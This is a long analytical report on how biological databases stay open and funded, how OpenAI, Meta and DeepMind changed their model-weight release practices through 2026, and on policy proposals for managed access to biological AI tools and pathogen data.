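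Copies protect the existing data if an archive closes. The INSDC's three archives hold the same records, and partners on several continents hold copies of the Protein Data Bank. Without copies, a single incident can make data unavailable. One expert ran a database in Berlin of hundreds of thousands of fossil plankton records, with funding in only 16 of the years since 1990. It went offline after a cyberattack on the museum that hosted it.

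Copying also has to be legal. Anyone may rehost UniProt's data. USGS lets anyone redistribute Landsat scenes, and Google and Amazon hold large collections of them, so if USGS began to charge, it could sell only new images. KEGG's users cannot legally set up a free copy, and GISAID's contract also forbids rehosting. TAIR lets others copy only data that is more than a year old.

A copy goes out of date unless someone maintains it. When Swiss-Prot introduced its fees, it left the previous release in the public domain, but companies paid for the newer ones because they needed the corrections and additions. An open licence would not have saved the jobs of FlyBase's curators, but it would have stopped their existing work from disappearing. That matters most for records that do not age, such as old satellite images or DNA sequences.

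Users can also help to save an archive if they can show what they would lose. *Bioinformatics on a national scale* (Baillie Gerritsen, Palagi and Durinx, 2017) reports that Swiss-Prot eventually received more than 2,500 messages of support, including some from Nobel laureates. USGS had download counts and could also survey its users because they register, for free. The INSDC's archives allow anonymous access, so they can count downloads but cannot easily ask who depends on them. FlyBase's users were vocal and easy to identify, but they still raised less than a tenth of its lost annual grant in the United States. Their appeal kept the database running until the government restored part of the money, though that was probably due more to a court ruling than to the appeal.

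### What open archives cost and what they are worth

Core biology databases cost little compared with research itself. Gabella and colleagues estimated their worldwide cost at about €190 million a year. They divided the €70 million cost of the main European databases by the 435 million people in the countries involved, then applied that cost per person to all of Europe, the United States and Japan. They call the result a rough estimate. It came to about 0.9% of what five large funders, including NIH and the Wellcome Trust, spent on the life sciences each year, so they proposed that funders set aside about 1% of their grants for databases. They worked for the institute that runs Swiss-Prot and stood to benefit, but even if the true cost were twice as high, it would be only about 1.8% of that spending.

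The value of open archives is much harder to measure because nobody pays a market price. Economists often use contingent valuation, asking users what they would pay if free access ended. Beagrie and Houghton (2016) did this for the European Bioinformatics Institute, which runs many of the databases in this section, and estimated a value of about £322 million a year, nearly seven times its running costs of £47 million. In a USGS study, Straub, Koontz and Loomis (2019) used a similar survey to estimate what each Landsat scene was worth to its user, then multiplied by the number of downloads to get $3.45 billion in benefits for 2017.

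These figures are probably better evidence that the archives are worth more than they cost than of how much more. Survey respondents do not have to pay the amounts they state, and they know that a high answer may protect a service they like. Multiplying by downloads also assumes that a laboratory that automatically collects 10,000 scenes values each one as highly as a farmer who picks a single image.

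Surveys also miss uses that nobody can foresee. The Global Biodata Coalition's *Why Sharing Biological Data is an Imperative, Not Simply an Option* reports that scientists had put some 30,000 coronavirus sequences in public databases before SARS-CoV-2 appeared, which let laboratories identify the new virus's relatives immediately. A survey in 2015 would have assigned those sequences little value.

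The coalition, a group of research funders and their partners, wants governments to commit to long-term support. But every country can use an open database whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to leave the funding to others. In 2016, according to Gabella and colleagues, China accounted for nearly 10% of UniProt's use, yet none of UniProt's three main funders was Chinese. TAIR's subscriptions did make China pay, but they delayed the data for everyone who did not pay. Funders have been slow to agree on anything better. *The missing link in FAIR data policy* reports that money for biological databases has stagnated or fallen after inflation, and that the Wellcome Trust, which helped to establish daily release in 1996, has ended its competitive funding for them.

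## What became of AI developers' promises of open release

AI developers also promised openness, with far more money at stake than any biology database needs. The companies made these promises on their own initiative, in blog posts and interviews, and no funder or contract enforced them.

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training to improve the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. A developer can publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, which is why people call such a model "open-weight" instead of open source. Or it can keep everything on its own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), usually for a fee.

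When a company moves from publishing weights to offering an API, its models become less open. The company can refuse customers, customers can't examine the model's internals or retrain it freely, and they lose access when the company switches the model off.

### OpenAI

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself that December as a non-profit research company with no need to make money. Its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", and it would share any patents with the world. This promise was weaker than many people later remembered, because it required nothing of anyone, gave no timetable and did not mention model weights. Donors had committed $1 billion, but the statement did not make their money conditional on openness. A later mission statement, from when OpenAI had 60 researchers and engineers, describes it as publishing at leading conferences and releasing open-source software tools.

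OpenAI's founders were already privately discussing an end to this openness. On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the research director, wrote to Elon Musk and other founders that it would make sense "to start being less open" as the technology advanced, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued it for abandoning its founding purpose. It had already said publicly, in its 2018 charter, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

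The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated plausible English text. OpenAI feared that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it published only a small version with 124 million weights. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 5 November. During those months it gave other research groups early access and monitored for misuse, and by November it reported no strong evidence of any. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy, which they had built using about $50,000 worth of computing.

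The timing fits quite well with OpenAI's explanation that it delayed releasing GPT-2's full weights for safety reasons. OpenAI was not yet selling models, so it had no model sales to protect, and it released the weights after nearly nine months, but it never published the training text.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 only through an API. It said that sales would pay for its research, that the model was too large for most people to run, and that controlling access would let it cut off users who misused the model. These reasons are plausible, but OpenAI's finances had changed since it announced GPT-2. In March 2019 it set up a profit-making arm because it expected to need billions of dollars for computing, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. In September 2020 Microsoft received an exclusive licence to GPT-3 itself. The need for investment, unlike the concern about misuse, explains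 why only one company should get the model.

OpenAI still described GPT-3's size, design and mix of training texts in a long paper. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out all of these, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Sutskever told The Verge that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", and that OpenAI had been wrong to share its work so openly. His statement is unusually direct evidence of motive, because a company has little to gain from ranking its commercial reason first.

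Anyone can still download GPT-2, but OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so nobody outside the company can repeat experiments that used them.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until August 2025, five years and nine months after GPT-2, although it released some models of other kinds, such as one that transcribes speech. The two new models, called gpt-oss, have a permissive licence that allows commercial use. Before the release, OpenAI's staff retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This test is more useful for open weights than checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, because outsiders can train the refusals away.

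Competition probably prompted OpenAI's return to releasing model weights. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model close to OpenAI's best public one in reasoning. Eleven days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but added that not all of his colleagues agreed. OpenAI presented gpt-oss as an American foundation for other developers to build on. Two days after releasing it, OpenAI launched the stronger GPT-5 without releasing its weights.

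### Meta

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, went much further than OpenAI and for a time became more open with each release.

| Date | Model | What outsiders could get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Llama | Weights, for approved researchers | No commercial use |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Weights | Separate permission for the very largest companies |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Weights, including those of Meta's best model | Much the same |
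| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Weights of two models; a larger third never appeared | Not licensed to developers based in the EU |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Use in Meta's apps; API for selected partners | No weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Weights of a small model | Almost none |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder | API and subscription | No weights |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Weights | Revenue limit for hosting companies; some banned uses |

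Meta released the first Llama under controlled access, but somebody posted the weights online within about a week. Meta made the next version, Llama 2, available to almost anyone. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, objected that Llama 2 did not qualify because Meta restricted its use, according to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’*.

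Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the company's case for open release in a July 2024 letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that developers want to adapt models to their own data without sending that data to a supplier. He also said Meta did not want to depend on a rival's closed system, as it depended on Apple's for its phone apps, and that it would not lose sales by giving models away because selling access to them was not its business. Merck had been in the same position when it paid for public gene fragments. According to Entrepreneur, Zuckerberg said Meta's models would have to be open "generation after generation" to become the industry standard.

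This sounded like a long-term commitment, but in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April, Zuckerberg had said that Meta would not release a model if its abilities changed so much that doing so seemed irresponsible. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short manifesto published on 30 July 2025, he wrote that Meta would be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases.

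The manifesto followed a bad spring for Meta's models. Reviewers had panned Llama 4, and Meta later admitted that it had used specially tuned, unreleased versions to get some of its benchmark scores, so the model the public downloaded was weaker than the one Meta advertised (Kahn, 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of the data company Scale AI for $14.3 billion and put its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory.

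That laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without the weights. Kahn called it even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, since few outsiders could use it except in Meta's own products. The launch announcement, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), gives no reason for the change. Zuckerberg said the same day that some later Muse models would be open, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Axios had reported before the launch that Meta would release open versions "eventually", once it was sure they added no new danger and had decided which parts to keep to itself. The technology writer M.G. Siegler was skeptical of the word "eventually".

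Wang later gave a safety reason. Telecomlive's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy* quotes him telling Bloomberg that Muse Spark had triggered "high risk areas" early in training, particularly in biology. Meta's documents are consistent with this. The company protected Muse Spark partly with filters that run on its own servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) judged the remaining risk acceptable "for release in Meta AI", the company's own assistant.

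Commercial reasons also fit the dates. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* says the new laboratory's priority was models that Meta could keep to itself and charge for. Meta's shares jumped 6% the day it introduced the closed model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026), though investors may have been responding to Meta having a competitive model again. By October Meta was selling Muse Wonder by API and subscription, so the business reason that Zuckerberg had given for openness in 2024 no longer held.

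Meta partly reversed course on 10 August 2026, when it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-weight model that can run on a laptop. Meta made it by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one's answers to many prompts. The release did not include Muse Spark, the larger model. This is similar to publishing a study's pooled results without its individual records, since a small model keeps much of the larger one's skill on common tasks but loses more on difficult ones.

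Zuckerberg published an essay of about 6,500 words on the same day. He told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discussed (Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026)). He also argued that the United States should help American open models compete with Chinese ones instead of restricting the Chinese models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests that Meta also had more self-interested motives, since it had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic, needed to reassure investors, and could use openness to win users and political support.

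Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that they were due within a few weeks, but they took more than nine weeks to arrive. Meta released them on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, three days after it launched Muse Wonder. It had also already built a version 1.3. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Wang then said Meta generally does not release its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

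Meta said in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, which could account for some of the delay in the open release. Safety also seems a sincere reason for keeping Muse Spark closed at first, but it does not explain why the open release came just after a better product went on sale. In 2024 outsiders could download Meta's best model on the day it was announced. Two years later they got the previous model, about six months after its first version appeared.

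The terms had also narrowed. Under the new licence, ordinary developers still pay nothing, but a company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once it passes $20 million in revenue over 12 months, according to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026). Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and nobody may use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure.

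### AlphaFold

A protein's shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts that shape from the protein's sequence. DeepMind trained it mainly on structures crystallographers had put in the Protein Data Bank, so it depended on the deposit rules those scientists had campaigned for.

After AlphaFold 2 won a protein structure prediction contest in November 2020, DeepMind said it would publish a paper and look for a way to provide broad access, but set no date. In July 2021 it published the method in *Nature*, released the code and weights, and opened a free database of predictions, which grew to more than 200 million structures. On the same day as the *Nature* paper, a team at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a rival model based partly on what DeepMind had said publicly about its method. This competition may have led DeepMind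 to publish sooner. The weights were initially licensed only for non-commercial use, a restriction DeepMind dropped in early 2022.

Alphabet, the parent of Google and DeepMind, founded a drug company called Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to build on this work. In January 2024 Isomorphic signed contracts with Eli Lilly and Novartis that together paid it $82.5 million upfront. AlphaFold 3 followed on 8 May. It could predict how a protein fits together with DNA or with a small molecule such as a drug, which is what drug companies most want to know.

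*Nature* published the paper without the code. Readers got a written outline of the algorithm and a website that at first allowed ten predictions a day. The site banned commercial use and accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so chemists couldn't test new ones. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, had asked for the code and not received it. He joined other scientists in an open letter complaining that nobody could check the results or build on them, and more than 1,000 people signed.

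DeepMind was open about its commercial reason. Pushmeet Kohli, a vice-president there, told *Nature*'s news team that it had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. DeepMind had also consulted more than 50 experts, including some in biosecurity, about the risks of release. *Nature*'s editors defended the exception by arguing that companies do most of the world's research but publish little of it, so a journal that insisted on code might get no paper at all. *Science* had accepted a similar arrangement with Celera in 2001.

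Within days of the protest, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months, and it did so on 11 November 2024. Anyone could download the code for non-commercial purposes, but DeepMind gave the weights only to academics who applied, at its discretion. The terms forbade using the model's predictions to train a competing model.

The timing supports the commercial explanation over the safety one. AlphaFold 2 came out before Alphabet had announced Isomorphic, a drug company that needed it, and AlphaFold 3 came out four months after Isomorphic signed its first large contracts. The November terms also excluded drug companies, which compete with Isomorphic, while admitting academics anywhere who met the conditions. A developer worried mainly about biological weapons would have had little reason to divide users this way.

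Other laboratories soon made up much of the difference. Days after DeepMind released the weights, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, a model of similar accuracy that companies could also use. The OpenFold Consortium, which drug companies help to fund, has worked on another. Like the companies that paid for the SNP Consortium, its members would rather share a basic tool than rent it from a rival.

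Isomorphic announced its next system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), in February 2026. The company reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a hard test of predicting how proteins bind to small molecules. Its technical report gave results but no method, code or weights. Isomorphic had never promised to release IsoDDE, so it broke no commitment. Still, less than five years after scientists got full access to AlphaFold 2, they got only a description of what its successor can do. Scientists who deposit structures still help to improve models they may never be able to use.

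### Promises without a funder

In the Human Genome Project, NIH and the Wellcome Trust could stop funding a centre that withheld its sequence data. AI developers mostly fund their work with investors' money or their own profits. Investors want a return, so those who control the budget usually prefer to sell the model. The only binding documents in these cases were the licences, which set terms for users.

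*Nature*'s editors had some leverage over DeepMind, which wanted the AlphaFold 3 paper in a prestigious journal, but they chose not to use it. Few AI companies need to publish in journals. OpenAI and Meta announce their models on their own websites, where no editor can set conditions for publication.

Public pressure worked best on promises with a date. DeepMind met its six-month deadline almost to the day, and Meta delivered Muse Spark 1.2, but weeks late. OpenAI's promise to encourage publication and Zuckerberg's "generation after generation" pledge had no deadline, so nobody could say when either company had broken its word. Three or four cases are too few to establish a rule, but NIH staff also found their undated six-month limit impossible to police.

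Llama 3.1 remains in use under its 2024 licence whatever Meta decides about its successors, so the models already released stayed open even where developers stopped releasing new ones openly. But old weights lose their value faster than old DNA sequences, because a better model replaces them within a year or so.

### Who releases strong weights in late 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest models closed. The best open-weight models come mostly from China, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Riley cites a comparison by Meta in which all three beat its own model, Muse Spark Open, on a coding test, where Kimi K3 scored 85 and Muse Spark Open 76.4. Muse Spark Open came first on a test of choosing and using software tools. On a test of office-style work, it was well ahead of two American open models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Thinking Machines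 Lab's Inkling.

In October, the French company Mistral released Large 4, a model with a trillion weights. Amazon distributes other companies' weights. According to Meta, customers can download those of Muse Spark Open through Amazon's cloud service SageMaker AI.

Most of these companies earn money from something other than the weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, and Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers. Mistral sells to European firms and governments that don't want to rely on American suppliers. Chinese companies have an extra reason to release weights, because foreign customers who would never send documents to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own machines. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that secrecy gives only a temporary lead in a fast-moving field, and that publishing attracts talent. Sutskever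 had also mentioned recruitment in 2016, when OpenAI was the newcomer.

European law offers a smaller incentive. Kitson notes that the EU's AI Act spares genuinely open-source models some paperwork unless they pose a systemic risk. Glimmer's licence probably qualifies as open source, but Muse Spark Open's probably doesn't, because it sets a revenue limit and bans some uses.

Few people can run the largest of these models themselves, even when the licence allows it. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open as the first model in its class to run on a desktop, but that desktop is two linked Apple computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. Everyone else rents it from a hosting company, much as they would a closed model, though they can choose among several hosts. Most developers also still withhold their training data. One exception is the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle,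 which has published the text used to train its OLMo models, though these are much less capable than the leading models.

A company has the strongest reasons to release its model weights when it is trying to catch up, and those reasons weaken as it succeeds. Alibaba released most of its Qwen models in 2025 but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, for paying customers, and Meta did much the same a year later with Muse Wonder. Mistral moved in the opposite direction. It became known for its free weights, then sold its first Large model only as a service in February 2024, but by December 2025 it was giving away Large 3 under a licence with almost no conditions.

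## Which of these designs can be applied to AI models and their training data

No funder or journal could make OpenAI or Meta keep its promises. Most attempts to apply rules from genomics to AI therefore concern models for biology, many of which universities build with public money and train on public data.

### Where the comparison holds

Model weights and DNA sequences are both files that cost almost nothing to copy and that nobody can take back once they are shared. Weights can also reveal some of their training data, since models sometimes memorise parts of it. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) reports one interviewee's view that such tools are simply a condensed form of their training data.

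A leading AI company has less to gain from sharing its models than a laboratory has from sharing its data. If 20 laboratories each put 1,000 gene variants they have classified in a public archive, each gets the use of 19,000 more. Models don't add to each other's value in the same way, because most users want only the best one. If 20 companies each released a model, the company with the best one would give its rivals an expensive product and get 19 weaker ones in return. Crystallographers campaigned for compulsory deposit because they all used each other's structures, but a leading AI company doesn't have that reason to want such a rule.

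Training data can be pooled much as genomes can. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that biological AI tools will keep depending on large data sets. Public bodies also fund many of these data sets, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* gives the US Department of Energy's research facilities as an example. Rules from genomics therefore tend to suit training data better than model weights.

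A developer that offers its model only through an API can cut off anyone who breaks the rules, which nobody could do with a public genome. Genetics has a close equivalent in imputation servers, which fill gaps in a person's genotype by comparing it with many other people's genomes. Researchers upload genotypes and get back completed versions without receiving the comparison genomes. In its December 2025 draft policy, NIH asked whether approved researchers should be able to run such servers themselves, provided a federal agency funded or operated them.

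### Grant conditions

Grant conditions cannot make the leading AI models open, since most are privately funded. They can apply to models that grantees build, and NIH has used such conditions to limit sharing.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, issued on 28 March 2025, treats a generative model trained on controlled-access data, including its weights, as a derivative of those data. Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep it after the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project.

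If a team trains a model on dbGaP genomes to predict which variants cause heart disease and publishes the results, scientists without approval for those data cannot test the model. After the project closes, nobody can test it unless another approved group retrains it. The rule protects participants but makes the science harder to check.

Two months later, NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the rule as a temporary pause and asked how developers could prevent leaks. A similar precaution, NIH's 2008 withdrawal of pooled results, lasted ten years for most studies. The risk of a leak varies more among models than among pooled results, because it depends on the training method and on how much data each participant contributed. NIH could let a team release a model once independent testers had tried and failed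 to recover individual records or work out who took part. This would take NIH more time than a ban, but it would give developers a reason to build safer models.

Carter and Butchello recommend that funders offer free or cheap computing to developers who check their users. This would help academic laboratories, which may have money to build a model but not to host it and vet applicants for years afterwards.

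### Licences and journal rules

A licence is better at keeping a model open, as with Llama 3.1, than at keeping it restricted. After the first Llama's weights leaked, Meta could not easily sue thousands of anonymous people who had copied them.

Carter and Butchello propose stricter licences for riskier biological tools. Anyone could use and pass on the safest ones, while users of the riskiest would sign an agreement not to share them. The developer would have to enforce these terms. No standard licences for such tools exist yet, so each laboratory has to pay for its own legal advice.

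Journals have more influence over academics than over AI companies, but they often demand too much openness from academics who build risky tools. Many require authors to release data and code, and several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees had to negotiate with publishers over what they could withhold.

As a compromise, *Science* published a Microsoft study of the checks that DNA suppliers run on customers' orders, with tiered access to the sensitive data and tools. A biosecurity non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, helped arrange the access. American officials sought a similar arrangement during the H5N1 dispute but could not set one up in time. Journals could make such arrangements routine by asking authors for an identifier from a host that vets users, just as they ask for a GenBank accession number.

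Publication embargoes have also reappeared. A small foundation in Carter and Butchello's case studies funds data sets that are ready for AI training, and generally gives their producers a period to publish or file patents first.

### Access committees and contracts

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security. The framework grades biological AI tools by how much they could help someone cause harm, then sets checks on users. The checks are one step looser for people who use a tool through an API, because the host can watch for misuse.

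| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2. Low | Identifiable users with a suitable affiliation | Anyone |
| 3. Medium | The same, if they have a reason to use it | Identifiable users with a suitable affiliation |
| 4. High | The same, if they have a specific project that needs it | The same, if they have a reason to use it |

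An automated check of an email address and a look at the user's institution may be enough for the second level. For the third, the host might call the applicant or look for scientific publications. For the fourth, it would also check grant documents or ask a colleague about the project. Carter and Butchello expect few tools to reach the upper levels.

An API can also widen access, since many biologists lack the computers or skills to run a large model themselves. But running the service costs money, and checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, established institutions. One interviewee said some scientists might avoid identifying themselves because they fear their research interests would expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees, says these committees took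 years to start rewarding open-source software and mostly would not reward a managed release. Genome sequencers similarly got little credit for releasing data early.

Contracts are the easiest of the older designs to apply to AI, because hosts already use them. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence. *Know your scientist*, a 2026 paper, proposes checks modelled on those that banks run on their customers. Research institutions would vouch for their staff, software would screen a model's answers, and the host would look for suspicious patterns over time. Hosts could introduce these checks through their terms of service without waiting for a law.

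GISAID's users have seen the drawback of letting one organisation both write and enforce a contract. An AI company could use safety terms to shut out a competitor or a critic, and outsiders might be unable to tell. Carter and Butchello want criteria that are transparent and consistently applied. Letting users appeal to somebody outside the company would protect them further. Checking people is not enough, as UK Biobank learned when hospital staff used colleagues' logins, so the system also needs checks on what leaves it.

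### Benefit sharing

Countries that supply viruses want vaccines in return. The equivalent for AI would give the suppliers of training data access to the resulting models or a share of the revenue. Protein crystallographers have a good claim to such a return, since DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the structures they had deposited and then limited how they could use AlphaFold 3.

But the Protein Data Bank cannot easily enforce such a claim, because anyone has been able to copy its structures for decades. Suppliers have leverage only over new data that a developer can't get elsewhere. Bargaining with virus samples has the same weakness. Funders are in a better position because they can set terms before the work begins. Carter and Butchello report that the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform that gives broad access to its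 biological AI tools.

Benefit sharing would be harder for general-purpose models, whose developers gather text from millions of sources. A levy on revenue, like the Cali Fund's, would be simpler, though a government would probably have to make it compulsory.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, February 2026), Bloomfield, Black and colleagues propose restricting a narrow set of the most dangerous pathogen data before developers can train AI models on it. They would leave almost all other biological data open. Michael Imperiale, a co-author, served on the board that reviewed the H5N1 papers.

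A companion paper by some of the same researchers, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), describes the system in detail. The system divides biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to how much the data might help an AI model design a more dangerous pathogen.

| Level | Data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | No restrictions |
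| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as how a virus spreads, for families likely to infect people | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
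| 4 | Data on altered viruses with worse traits than natural ones, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

Read literally, level 1 is fairly broad and would end anonymous downloads of new virus genomes from GenBank. GISAID's registration might satisfy it, but Pathoplexus would have to change how it works.

The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw data that are already public. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would have to review the classification by a set deadline. A scientist who disagreed could appeal to an independent body. The deadline and the appeal address complaints about NIH's access committees, which can take months to decide and whose decisions are hard to appeal.

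Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. They argue that NIH should not both fund research and judge its risks. The rules would also bind private companies, which grant conditions do not cover.

At levels 3 and 4, scientists would run their software on a secure platform and take away only results that had passed a check. They could not export the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data. Congress would have to pay for the platform, including enough computing power to train AI models, because small laboratories could not otherwise afford to comply.

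### Outbreaks, determined users and rules that spread

Data controls could do the most harm at the start of an outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the University of Virginia academic, who otherwise praises the proposal, applies it to early 2020. Within weeks of the first genome's release, laboratories were measuring how the new coronavirus attached to human cells, and vaccine designers were using the results before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under the proposal's level 3 or 4.

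Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that causes a significant, continuing outbreak. But somebody would have to decide that an outbreak was significant, and in January 2020 nobody knew how far the new coronavirus would spread. It would be faster to lift the restrictions automatically as soon as a country reported human cases of a new virus to WHO, and the board could restore them later if the threat faded. This would release some sensitive data for outbreaks that turned out to be small, which seems acceptable when the virus is already infecting people.

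Another objection is that controls won't stop people determined to get around them. Early tests suggest that withholding virus data from training makes a biological model worse at virus-related tasks, but that people with the weights and the missing data can reverse some of the effect. *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a 2025 review, reports that some experts doubt excluding data would achieve much, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that they would have to revise the levels if models could learn the dangerous skills from ordinary sequences alone.

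They reply that computing and AI software are becoming easier to get, while new laboratory data on viruses remain expensive and need expertise to produce. Controlling data can therefore slow people down even if it doesn't stop everyone. It would work much less well if a major research country kept publishing similar data, and they accept that it needs wide international adoption in the long run.

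The third worry is that access rules tend to spread beyond their original purpose. NIH's December 2025 draft would extend its controls from genomes to data such as brain scans. The Adolescent Brain and Cognitive Development Study, which follows thousands of American children, objected that the draft would cover nearly all NIH-funded research on people, even if they could not be identified, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists challenge NIH's proposed human-data access policy* (2026). It estimated that upgrading data archives to the required security standard could cost an institution hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. AAU, an association of leading research universities, said the draft would restrict an unprecedented amount of data and did not appear to match the risks.

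Bloomfield and colleagues try to prevent this with narrow definitions, appeals and regular reassessment. Reassessment depends on officials' willingness to loosen a rule, which is riskier for them than leaving it alone. The HapMap consortium dropped its licence once a measurable condition was met, and the data levels could have a similar trigger. For example, a restriction might expire unless new tests showed that the data still gave AI models a dangerous ability they would otherwise lack.

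### Review before release and the case for open weights

Unlike the H5N1 researchers, an AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still add safeguards or switch the model off after release. If it makes the weights public, its last chance to act is just before it does so.

Developers have mostly reviewed their own models, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss, but members of Congress want the government to be involved. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), published in September, describes a Senate draft that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws.

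Three more detailed proposals followed, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The differences matter for open weights:

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
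- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations to evaluate models and would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies used or released them. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against other people.

Emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act could begin almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. An order to halt a model is useful only while somebody can switch it off, so approval before release matters far more for open-weight models. Liability could also be a greater burden for open developers, who cannot monitor or correct the copies that other people run. If the final law covered those copies, a small developer might decide that releasing weights was too risky.

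In September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026). A strict approval rule for American weights could work against that aim, because users who wanted a downloadable model could still choose a Chinese one.

Open weights also let researchers repeat experiments years later and let hospitals keep patients' records on their own computers. Carter and Butchello, who favour managed access, accept that peer review and further development often require the full model, and want hosts to treat both as legitimate reasons for access.

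The main argument for restricting a model's release is that users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can withdraw the weights if something goes wrong. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the researchers behind the data levels, made a similar argument about dangerous data in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Pannu said that legitimate researchers should have access, but objected to posting the data "where no one can track who downloads it". Pannu also argued that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, so it is worth preventing the worst outcomes even without knowing how likely they are. That is a good reason to test a model carefully before release, but taken alone it could justify withholding almost any new model.

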